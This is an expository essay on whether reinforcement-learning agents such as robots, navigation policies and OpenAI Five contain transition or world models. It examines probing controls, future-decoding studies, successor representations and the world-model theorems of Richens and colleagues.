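Engineers who want a robot to remember something often train it to do so, which changes what a successful probe means. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to climb stairs without cameras. During training, an additional network had to reconstruct the robot's velocity and the height of the surrounding ground from the robot's memory, so the memory contains this information, as expected. The additional network plays no part in choosing actions, so Pan and colleagues tested whether the information also survives in the layers that choose them. In the last layer before the action, linear probes predicted the slope of the ground ahead with an R² of 0.66 and the surrounding heights with an R² of 0.54. The reconstruction task did not train these layers directly, so the result makes it more likely that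 the policy uses the information, although the probes show only that the information persists.

The same layer predicted the *reconstructed* slope much better than the true one, with an R² of 0.93. The layer therefore retains the robot's own estimate, including its errors. In one run, when a foot hit the first step of a staircase with a slope of about 0.3 radians, the estimate rose to only 0.175. It then overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second and approached the true value after about a second, once a foot stood on the step.

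A robot's errors can also be evidence of how it makes its estimates. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes a legged robot whose controller learns to estimate the mass and balance of its load. The controller was trained with loads of up to 8 kilograms. With loads of 9 to 12 kilograms, its errors grew for mass, inertia and the height of the centre of mass, but not much for the centre's horizontal position. Like the estimator of Yu and colleagues, the controller seems to rely on familiar patterns of movement rather than general laws of motion.

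### What to compare a probe's score with

Suppose a probe predicts the friction under the wheeled robot from its memory with an R² of 0.9. How impressive that is depends on how well the same probe does elsewhere.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require of a learned world model that a probe should do worse on the **raw inputs** (here the recent sensor readings and motor commands) than on the agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell from their agent's memory whether its last move had ended in a collision with 98 percent accuracy, which they compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A comparison with the agent's position readings would have been more demanding, because it receives one at every step and two successive readings already show whether it moved forward by its usual 25 centimetres.

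An untrained network is another useful comparison, because even random connections mix recent inputs into a memory from which a probe can sometimes extract the answer. The trained blind agents easily outperformed untrained ones. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the comparison on agents with a depth camera, the untrained network scored slightly higher on overlap, at 42.9 percent against 40.1 percent. The trained network scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space, at 61.8 percent against 53.1 percent. The researchers judged the evidence inconclusive. A camera supplies so much of the map that it is hard to tell what the memory has added.

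**Shuffled labels** can show whether a probe has only memorised its examples. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 moments on each of 100 floors and tests the probe on randomly chosen moments. Every floor in the test then also appears in the training data. If the memory contains a trace of something specific to each floor, such as a bump near the start, the probe can identify the floor and give its friction even if the memory doesn't encode friction. To check for this, the researcher gives every floor the friction value of another floor and retrains the probe. If it still scores well, it is recognising floors. Testing on new floors avoids the problem, and Akkaya and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both tested their probes in new environments. Wijmans and colleagues used a related control when they decoded where an agent had been 100 steps earlier. The average error was 1.0 metre with the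 agent's own memory and 3.2 metres with a memory from a different trip.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still decode something other than its target. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) asked whether a policy's memory contains the *value gradient*, which describes how the total future cost would change if the present state were slightly different. They trained policies to bring an oscillating system to rest, and a linear probe recovered the optimal value gradient from one common type of network with an R² of 0.870. A linear function of the system's true state, with no network involved, also reached 0.870, so the network could have achieved its score just by tracking the present state. Of the six types of network trained on reward alone, only one clearly exceeded what the state could explain, with an R² of 0.909. Even that network could have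 learned during training which gradient goes with which state, so its score is not clear evidence of foresight.

### Why a perfect score would not reveal a transition model

A probe with good controls supports the claim that a policy's memory contains information about the environment. To test whether their policies used this information, Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory and Wijmans and colleagues shortened it. These tests show that the policies rely on memory, but not that they rely on the cube's size or the floor plan. Only Li, Wu and colleagues altered the components that their analysis had identified.

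Greater accuracy would not make any of these probes better evidence of a transition model. Yu and colleagues trained one policy with the true friction as an input. A probe on that policy's inputs would read the friction perfectly before the network had computed anything. A probe can therefore score perfectly on a network that has no information about what its actions would do.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar point about robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into actions. It proposes a different kind of probe, which receives the network's activations and a candidate series of actions, and predicts a physical quantity after those actions. This comes much closer to testing for a transition model, but the probe may be making the prediction itself. Suppose it receives the stored friction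 of 0.20 from the reactive puck controller, along with a launch speed of 1.5 metres per second. With enough training examples, it can learn to calculate that the puck will stop after 0.57 metres. The stopping formula is then in the probe, and the controller has contributed only the friction. A researcher can check for this by training an identical probe on the true friction and the launch speed. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's success is no evidence that the controller can predict where the puck will stop.

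## Experiments that decode the agent's future

A probe that decodes friction or a floor plan from an agent's memory may only be recovering information the sensors have already supplied. No sensor has yet measured where the agent will be in six seconds, and predicting that seems to require knowing both what the agent will do and how the world will respond. If a probe can decode this future position from the memory, the agent may have worked out both, and several research groups have treated such predictions as evidence of planning.

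A simple robot shows the problem with this. It patrols a corridor 20 metres long at one metre per step and turns round whenever it touches an end wall. Its memory holds only its position and direction. A researcher records many patrols and trains a probe, a small network, to predict the next ten positions from the memory. When the robot is at the 15-metre mark heading east, the probe returns 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15, all correct. The probe predicts the turn five steps early, although nothing in the robot represents a turn until the robot touches the wall. It has learned from the recordings that the robot always turns at the wall.

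The same thing can happen with any agent that behaves regularly. If its present state largely settles what it will do, then a memory that contains the present state also contains enough to predict the future. This gives an *on-policy prediction*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent behaves as it usually does. It requires no transition model, as the formula for the agent's movement from state s to state s′ shows:

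T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a. If the agent never takes an action, that probability is zero and the action drops out of the sum. Suppose the corridor has an open door to a stairwell at the 12-metre mark, and the robot always drives past it. The probe can be right every time without any information about what would happen if the robot turned through the door. That would require an *action-conditioned prediction*, a prediction of what follows a specified action, including one the agent would not take.

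### A fast robot in a real building

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a wheeled robot over 262 trips through a real building, looking for prediction and planning. They trained its recurrent policy in simulation for 500 million steps with PPO, a model-free algorithm. The policy receives camera images, distance readings, two estimates of the robot's position and speed, the coordinates of the goal and its own last action. Three times a second, it chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed.

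One policy was trained in a simulator that reproduced the real robot's delayed response to commands. It reached the goal on 92.5 percent of real trips, compared with 10 percent for a policy trained in a simulator where speeds changed instantly. Janny and colleagues wanted to know whether the first policy had learned to work like a Kalman filter, predicting the robot's movement from its commands and then correcting the prediction with sensor readings.

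To find out, Janny and colleagues altered the simulated robot's response time, damping or top speed, or added noise to its *odometry*, the position estimate that comes from counting wheel turns. To compare the changes in dynamics on a common scale, they replayed 1,000 five-second series of commands on the original and altered robots and measured the average distance between the paths. Noise in the odometry reduced success the most, but changes in response time and damping reduced it almost as much. They take this to suggest that the policy both predicts and corrects.

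A reactive policy would also perform worse after these changes. If it has learned to brake half a metre before a doorway, it will overshoot on a robot that responds more slowly. Janny and colleagues point out that an altered robot is unfamiliar to the policy and may also be harder to drive. They trained another policy on varied dynamics and gave it an encoding of the true parameters, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. This policy regained some of the lost success, but a reactive controller can use such parameters just as well.

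Another of their tests fits the Kalman explanation less well. They replaced one type of policy input at a time with data from other scenes and calculated how much each type contributed to success. Odometry and distance readings contributed the most. The last action contributed much less, although a Kalman filter needs it to make its prediction. This result isn't decisive, because the policy computes its actions from its memory and could recover the last action from there.

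### Six seconds ahead

Janny and colleagues then recorded 500,000 simulated trips and trained probes to predict the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps, which cover about six seconds. They tested three kinds of probe on 39,000 trajectories in unfamiliar buildings:

| Probe | Information it receives | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The robot's present memory | 0.767 m |
| Rolled forward | The present memory, repeatedly updated by the agent's own recurrent network without new observations | 0.564 m |
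| Linear with goal and action | The present memory, the goal, and the action taken just before the predicted moment | 0.441 m |

The simulated robot could travel about six metres in this time, so even the largest error is fairly small. Janny and colleagues argue that such accuracy requires the agent to have both a learned notion of dynamics and a "latent plan". They also point to predicted paths that change direction where the robot did.

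The patrol robot's probe predicts changes of direction too. The policy's inputs already include the robot's position, speed and goal, so a formula that extended the robot's current motion and bent the path towards the goal might also do quite well. Janny and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a probe trained on the raw inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from anything the policy computed.

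The smallest error is the least informative about a plan, because that probe receives information from the future. To predict the position at step 20, it gets the action that the robot chose at step 19, some six seconds after the researchers recorded the memory. By then, the robot may have seen a doorway or a person that was previously out of view. Janny and colleagues stress that their probes receive no later observations, but later actions depend on them. A sharp left turn at step 19 would give the probe information about an obstacle that the earlier memory could not have contained.

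Rolling the memory forward seems closer to testing the agent's own predictions, but the recurrent network normally needs new observations at every step. Janny and colleagues replaced them with the output of an extra three-layer network, which they trained to make the predictions accurate. The extra network could therefore have learned how the robot moves. The researchers call the results "lukewarm" and note that the policy has no access to this network. One could check its contribution by attaching the same kind of network to an untrained recurrent network and training it in the same way.

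### What the robot's memory does

Janny and colleagues also trained a probe to draw the free and blocked space in a 3 by 3 metre square around the robot. The maps matched the real building well, even near doors and glass walls, but had large errors in the depth sensors' blind zone. A memory that combined many past views should fill in some of this zone from what the robot had just seen, so much of the decoded map may come from the current distance readings.

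Janny and colleagues tested the use of memory more directly by erasing it during real trips. Success fell from 100 percent to 85 percent when they erased it every 30 seconds, 80 percent every 10 seconds and 75 percent every 3 seconds. Each figure comes from at most 20 trips, so a five-point difference is about one trip. They attribute the decline to the robot forgetting where it has been and getting stuck. The robot still completed most trips with no memory older than three seconds, so on those trips it did not depend on keeping a long-range plan in memory. It might, however, have worked out a new plan after each erasure.

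The 100 percent figure comes from the normal setup, which erases the robot's memory once it is within two metres of the goal. When the robot kept its memory, it tended to stop too early and succeeded only 40 percent of the time.

Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans. They describe a form of "tunnel vision", in which the robot tried routes that a person could have ruled out. On one trip, it headed into a blocked passage although the blockage was visible from the start. It also failed every time to travel between two places that were close in a straight line but far apart on foot. A policy that heads for the goal and steers round obstacles would make these mistakes, and so would a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead.

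### Predictions that the agent has stored

One trip looked more like replanning. Besides the policy, PPO trains a *critic* to estimate the *value* of the current situation, which is the total future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. People were blocking a door on the robot's route. The critic's estimate fell as the robot looked for another way, and became negative when the robot could not get past some glass panels. The estimate rose sharply as soon as the robot gave up on getting past them, and the robot eventually reached the goal through a different door. Janny and colleagues see this as a modest sign that the agent keeps track of its progress through a plan.

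But the critic only returns a number, computed from the same memory the policy uses. It doesn't choose the robot's actions. In training, dead ends would often have come before low rewards and open routes before high ones, so the critic could learn to tell dead ends from open routes without evaluating any route.

An agent can learn values by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step from state s to state s′, with reward r, it adjusts its estimate by a small fraction η of the error:

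V(s) ← V(s) + η · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Over many trips, information about a distant reward spreads backwards from state to state. The agent can later look up the estimate without simulating anything. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *predictive model*, which can be run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from a *predictive representation*, which stores the answers to certain questions.

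The stored answers can be about places as well as rewards. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how to learn a representation in which two states are similar if similar states follow them. This is the *successor representation*. For each pair of states, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after leaving the first, again with a discount for later visits:

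M(s, s̃) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) | s₀ = s ].

Suppose the corridor robot makes a single trip east that ends at a charger at the 20-metre mark, and γ is 0.9. Its entries for the 15-metre mark are 1 for 16 metres, 0.9 for 17, 0.81 for 18, 0.73 for 19, 0.66 for 20 and 0 for every place behind the robot. A probe could read the rest of the route, in order, from these numbers. The robot can learn them with the same kind of update used to learn values, by comparing each place with the next one along its usual route.

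The value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward at that place. If the charger is worth 10, the value at 15 metres is 6.6. If an engineer moves the charger to 18 metres and tells the robot, the value becomes 8.1 without any new trips. This flexibility resembles planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) builds on the successor representation to explain how brains might evaluate actions by their long-run consequences.

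A change in the corridor would distinguish stored predictions from planning. Suppose someone closes a fire door at 17 metres. The stored entries still predict that the robot will reach 18, 19 and 20 metres, and they will change only as it runs into the door on later trips. A planner that learned about the door could change one transition in its model and recalculate.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) conclude in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that the value function of an agent trained to play Crafter forms a world model of the game. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, then edited the game states shown to its critic, adding or removing one item while keeping everything else the same. In 95.61 percent of cases, the critic gave the highest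 value to the state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe.

The edits rule out the possibility that the critic responds to diamonds alone. But a diamond together with a pickaxe also often precedes reward, and the critic could learn this pattern without representing what mining does. Naderi and colleagues changed the state, not the action, and the critic returned only a single number for how good the state was.

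The agent's behaviour in the same game could also look like foresight. It ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava, almost always when it was low on food, water or energy. These shortages gradually reduce the agent's health, which carries a penalty, while lava ended the episode without one. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised that its health was about to decline, but training would reinforce this habit whenever it avoided a penalty, whether or not the agent predicted anything. The habit disappeared when they added a penalty for dying.

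### Reading plans from OpenAI Five

Researchers made similar claims in 2019 about OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 that April. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 40 minutes. Five copies of one recurrent network, each with its own memory, controlled the heroes on a team. OpenAI trained the network with PPO, mostly by having it play against itself.

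In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict events from a hero's memory. These decoders predicted where the hero would go, which towers it would help destroy, whether it would soon kill or die, and which buildings the enemy would destroy. The training data came in 34-second pieces, too short to show many of the events, so they trained the decoders like value functions. If an event had not happened by the end of a piece, they used the decoder's own prediction at that point as the target for earlier moments.

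Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the system played against itself and examined its two games against the champions. They reported evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first of those two games, for example, the decoders indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them.

Their results for the enemy's objectives suggest another explanation. The decoders could predict these too, and kept getting better at it until the end of training, long after predictions of the team's own objectives had peaked. An agent doesn't plan its enemy's attacks, so its memory must contain information about the present, perhaps the positions of the heroes and the condition of the towers, from which a decoder can predict what the enemy will do. Similar information could be enough to predict what the agent's own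 team will do. The decoders also predicted heroes' deaths, which agents don't plan either.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They used similar decoders and prevented those for buildings from influencing the agent's training, so these decoders did not train the agent to store the information they found.

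In one episode, the predictions that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan. But an agent that attacked whatever was nearby would produce the same rise and fall, because heroes next to a tower are more likely to destroy it than heroes who are running away.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) lists future decoding as a way to find out how far ahead an agent plans. Its model-free agents search a large world for food and water while avoiding predators, and a linear decoder predicts their future positions from the agents' memory. The researchers trained the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter, when the agents were often returning to places they had already found.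 The decoder may therefore have learned their usual routes in that particular world. The researchers compared it with a baseline derived from average displacement, but a baseline that used the agent's position and heading would have been harder to beat.

Agents that are known not to plan provide another useful comparison. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used the internal states of several agents to predict their next five actions. Access to these states brought similar gains for MuZero and for Thinker, an agent that learns how to plan with a model. The results were less clear for DRC, a recurrent network that may plan implicitly, and IMPALA, which served as the non-planning agent. The paper gives two possible explanations for these agents. The internal states might store plans, or they might just describe the present in a form that is easier to learn from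 than the raw state. (In the same spirit, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which decodes future tokens from language models, uses general text as a negative control.)

### Predicting what the agent does not do

The evidence would be stronger if an agent's internal states contained accurate predictions of outcomes that the agent does not bring about. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes state extrapolation from action-conditioned prediction. State extrapolation estimates P(sₜ₊ₖ | o≤ₜ), the probability of a future state given the observations so far. An action-conditioned model estimates P(sₜ₊ₖ | o≤ₜ, aₜ), which also depends on the action. Only the action-conditioned model can serve as a forward simulator for improving a policy. In the paper's example, an agent proposes a new building, a separately trained model predicts that this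 would leave the agent short of minerals, and the agent trains a worker instead.

The test needs to give the probe actions that the researcher chooses independently of the situation, not just the agent's recorded actions. If a robot brakes only when something is in its way, a probe trained on recordings of it might predict a blocked path even when someone forces the robot to brake on an open floor. As with the puck, the researcher also has to check that the probe isn't computing the consequences itself.

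None of the decoding studies above meets these requirements. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) comes closer in one respect, since it probes a robot policy for state transitions and compares the results with probes on the policy's input embeddings. Probes on the internal activations predicted the transitions better, which suggests that the network computes some of this information itself. However, the decoded transitions could still be the ones that usually follow the policy's own actions.

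*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) covers a wider range of actions. It trains probes on the activations of language models that write plans, and one set of probes predicts which actions are valid. Invalid actions often make up more than 90 percent of the examples, so these probes must classify many actions that a correct plan would not include. However, a model could represent whether an action is possible without representing its result. A second set of probes predicts which facts will be true after the next action, which is closer to what a transition model does.

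In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Goldie, Richens and colleagues (2026) recover predictions of actions' effects from an agent's stored values. An agent can store a value for each action in each state, including actions it would not choose. Many transition models could be consistent with the values for a single reward function, but each additional reward function narrows the possibilities. Goldie and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich set of rewards leaves only one accurate model, and they introduce a method, *P-learning*, to extract it.

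P-learning extracted a transition model from the stored values of an agent that had learned only to move a simulated arm to given positions. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal even for goals that involved velocity. So stored values can contain a transition model that is useful for new tasks. However, the agent itself need not use that model, because P-learning does the extraction and the agent can continue to choose the action with the highest stored value.

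An agent is more likely to use its predictions if it cannot do its task without them. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) made prediction necessary through *observational dropout*, which limits how often an agent sees the real environment during training. The agent learned a model that filled in the missing observations, without being trained to predict the future. This is good evidence of prediction, but an agent may need such a model only to keep track of the present. The Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues comes closest to showing that predicted futures influence an agent's choices, because it combines decoding the agent's future with interventions on what the probes find.

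## Theorems that link competence to a model of the environment

Researchers can use probes to look for a transition model inside a network. They can also try to prove that any agent that performs well enough must have one. With such a proof, the wheeled robot's driving alone could be enough to settle the claim about prediction.

The best-known early attempt at such a theorem is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room. Conant and Ashby conclude that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

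The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It defines success by how predictable the regulator makes the outcome. Richens and colleagues point out that it only shows that the best regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. This mapping from states to responses counts as the "model", even if every state gets the same response. A heater stuck on full power could therefore count as having a "model" if it always brought the room to 35 degrees.

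Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result for an environment with finitely many states and actions. The probability P of reaching a given next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other.

The agent also receives a goal. A simple goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its depth is then the depth of the longest alternative. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 percent of the time.

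Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n. By their Theorem 1, its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, and the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, has the same bound at a depth of 451. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action damages the robot 1 percent of the time, the bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability of damage, so a competent agent might not represent the danger at all.

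### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can infer it from the robot without watching any pushes.

The researcher sets a goal that requires the robot to push the door ten times, returning to its starting place after each push. The robot can achieve the goal in two ways. Either it first flashes a green light and the door then opens at most k times, or it first flashes a red light and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which light to flash. These are its chances of success:

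| k | Green: at most k openings | Red: more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The researcher repeats the question with larger and larger values of k and notes where the robot switches from red to green. It switches at k = 7, so the researcher divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability at 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range.

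A less reliable robot might miss the right switching point, but only by a little. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at 7, because switching at 6 or 8 would reduce its performance too much. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Each push uses two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the outcome, and the light adds a single subgoal to the whole goal. A goal with ten pushes therefore has a depth of 21, and the depth of 51 in the earlier calculation corresponds to 25 pushes. To recover the whole transition function, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

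The procedure requires that the robot can retry any number of times. The puck-sliding robot gets only one launch, so the theorem does not cover its task.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and planned with it, but the procedure had access only to their choices. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the least experienced agents, increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was recovering the agents' own mistaken models.

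Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound in Theorem 1 useless, but the procedure still worked well on average. The agents had explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there. It leaves open whether model-free training produces agents competent enough for the theorem to apply.

### Agents with only immediate goals

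Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at a depth of one. Theorem 2 shows that no proof could give one for agents at this depth, which are *myopic*, meaning that all their goals must be achieved by their next step.

Suppose the robot's goal is to have the door open one step from now. Pushing works 70 percent of the time and knocking 20 percent, so it pushes. It would also push if the figures were 7 and 2 percent, because it only needs to know which action is better. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from a myopic agent's choices, even if it makes the best choice for every immediate goal. Their argument uses environments in which all actions have identical effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

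This is consistent with the puck controller example. An outsider can use the controller's launch speeds to work out how far a puck will slide, but does so by assuming that the puck stops where the controller aims it. Without some such assumption, the outsider could conclude from the choice of speed only that no other speed was more likely to succeed.

Theorem 2 is about how far ahead an agent's goals lie, not how it chooses its actions, so a myopic agent is not the same as a reactive one. A reactive policy can pursue distant goals well if training has taught it which action to take in each situation.

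### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 covers agents that see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Robots often can't observe all of the relevant state, and many trained policies choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that chose between the green and red lights by tossing a coin would succeed half the time. This is at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate on these goals would be at most 0.5, even without any information about the door. Below that rate, the choices are informative, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't choose at random. With 25 pushes, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.105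 to about 0.19.

The extension to hidden states looks more relevant to a robot that can't see the friction, but it relies on goals that don't penalise the robot for taking a long time. After flashing its light, the robot can wander at random, and it will eventually reach the door and push it. It needs to know how likely the door is to open, but not its own location. Cifuentes notes that the robot could achieve the goal without realising it, since the goal refers to the true state and the robot sees only its observations. If the goals referred to observations, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. The result might also be false if the goals penalised slowness, as the training of most robots does.

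Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot has to choose between "the door opens three times in a row" and "the door stays shut on the next push". The probabilities are 0.34 and 0.30, so it chooses the first. If the first goal instead requires four openings in a row, its probability falls to 0.24, and the robot chooses the second. From these two choices alone, the researcher can infer that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

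### Certifying one transition at a time

Theorem 1 requires the same maximum failure rate on every goal up to depth n, but a real agent is usually good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and the goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit short of 100 percent as goals get deeper.

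They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, like the goals about the door. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices are enough to estimate the probability of that transition, however badly it does on others. In one of their experiments with n = 100, the guaranteed upper bound on the error was about 0.007, compared with 0.053 from Theorem 1.

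Lu and colleagues also tested the method in a 625-cell maze, where an agent planned routes with a model learned from limited experience. The agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

Certification, however, requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, for comparison. Engineers who train a robot in simulation can get this probability from the simulator. They could then check whether the robot's choices reflect what happens when it brakes on ice, without assuming that it understands everything else.

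### Agents that adapt to changed environments

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a controller trained with domain randomization. The theorem is about an agent with many goals in one unchanging environment, whereas the wheeled robot has one goal, to stop on the mark, and faces many different floors. The robot also has no input for goals, so a researcher couldn't ask it the questions about the door.

An earlier theorem looks like a better match. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent with a single objective performs well across a large set of changed environments, its policy determines an approximate *causal model* of the environment. A causal model describes how the variables in the environment affect one another and what would happen if someone changed them.

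The procedure again relies on finding the point where the agent's prediction changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a floor will be slippery, and after rain the floor is slippery with probability 0.8. A researcher tells the agent that it has rained and that someone will dry the floor with probability r, which reduces the chance of a slippery floor to 0.8(1 − r). As r increases, the agent should predict "slippery" until that chance falls to one half, at r = 0.375. From this value of r, the researcher can calculate the probability that the floor is slippery after rain, 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

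With enough changes of this kind, the procedure recovers the causal relations among all the variables that affect the reward, including ones the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt prove this for almost all environments, except a few where the probabilities happen to cancel. When the shortfall in performance is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue different goals in a fixed one. Suppose a floor always becomes wet and slippery at the same moment. To plan on that floor, an agent only needs to know that the two happen together. To adapt when someone treats the floor so that it stays rough when wet, the agent also needs to know that the water caused the slipperiness. Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this sort to show that a transition function may not contain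 all the causal information needed to adapt.

### What the result requires of a randomized controller

Richens and Everitt list changes to a transition function among the changes an agent might face, and they cite the study that trained a puck-pushing robot with randomized dynamics as an example. But such a robot doesn't meet all the premises of their theorem.

The agent has to do well under every local change to every relevant variable, and under every random mixture of such changes. Domain randomization covers parameters chosen by an engineer, each within a certain range. The reactive puck controller adapts to any uniform friction it was trained on, but it misses the target when the surface changes halfway. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This controller could have learned little more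 than which launch speed goes with which friction and distance.

In the basic version of the theorem, the agent also knows what has changed. A robot has to infer the change, which it could do by estimating the friction. The proof still works if the robot then performs nearly as well as possible, but any mistakes it makes while estimating the friction count against its performance and weaken the guarantee.

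Another premise is that no single policy is best in all the environments. Changes in friction usually satisfy this premise. If one cautious way of driving were best on every floor, a robot could handle all of them without any information about friction.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its reward. This holds for predicting whether a floor will be slippery, since the prediction doesn't change the floor, but not for driving, where the robot's commands determine where it ends up. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory, and applies it to tasks with hidden states.

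In a shorter version of this work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), the procedure for the extension requires an agent that makes the best possible decision after every change, a full specification of the reward, and advance knowledge of which variables the decision directly affects. The procedure doesn't recover the probabilities for those variables. For a driving robot, those variables would include its next speed and position, which a transition model should predict.

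The theorems on changed environments give good reason to expect that a policy that can handle more varied changes carries more information about causes, but they don't establish that a controller trained on a range of frictions contains a transition model.

### When an intervention test becomes circular

Interpretability researchers often test for a world model by editing a representation inside a network and checking whether the agent then behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning when they are used to establish that an agent has a world model. The theorem on changed environments implies that an agent that responds well to a sufficiently wide range of changes must have a causal model. A researcher who assumes the agent will respond well has therefore assumed much of what the test is supposed to prove.

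The warning applies most clearly when researchers assume that the agent will respond sensibly. An experiment that measures the response isn't circular, because the agent might respond badly, but its result covers only the changes that the researchers tried. For example, overwriting the puck controller's friction estimate shows only that the controller adapts to a different uniform friction. To conclude that it has a general model of sliding objects, researchers would have to assume that it adapts to other changes too, and it doesn't adapt to the two-part surface.

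### A model in the policy, but not necessarily in use

Even an agent that met every premise of Theorem 1 might not be a planner. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a transition model, but not whether the agent uses that model for planning.

A large lookup table shows why. The environment in their experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, the proof needs only the agent's first move for each value of k. With 25 tries per goal, that is about 50,000 moves. A designer could calculate these in advance and store them. The agent would also need to return to the right state after each try, and a second table with 400 entries could give the best action for every pair of current state and destination.

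This agent would perform perfectly on every goal in the proof, and the researcher could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. But it would never predict the result of an action. The designer used the probabilities to fill in the table, and the researcher recovers them by comparing entries. A network could acquire such a table through training.

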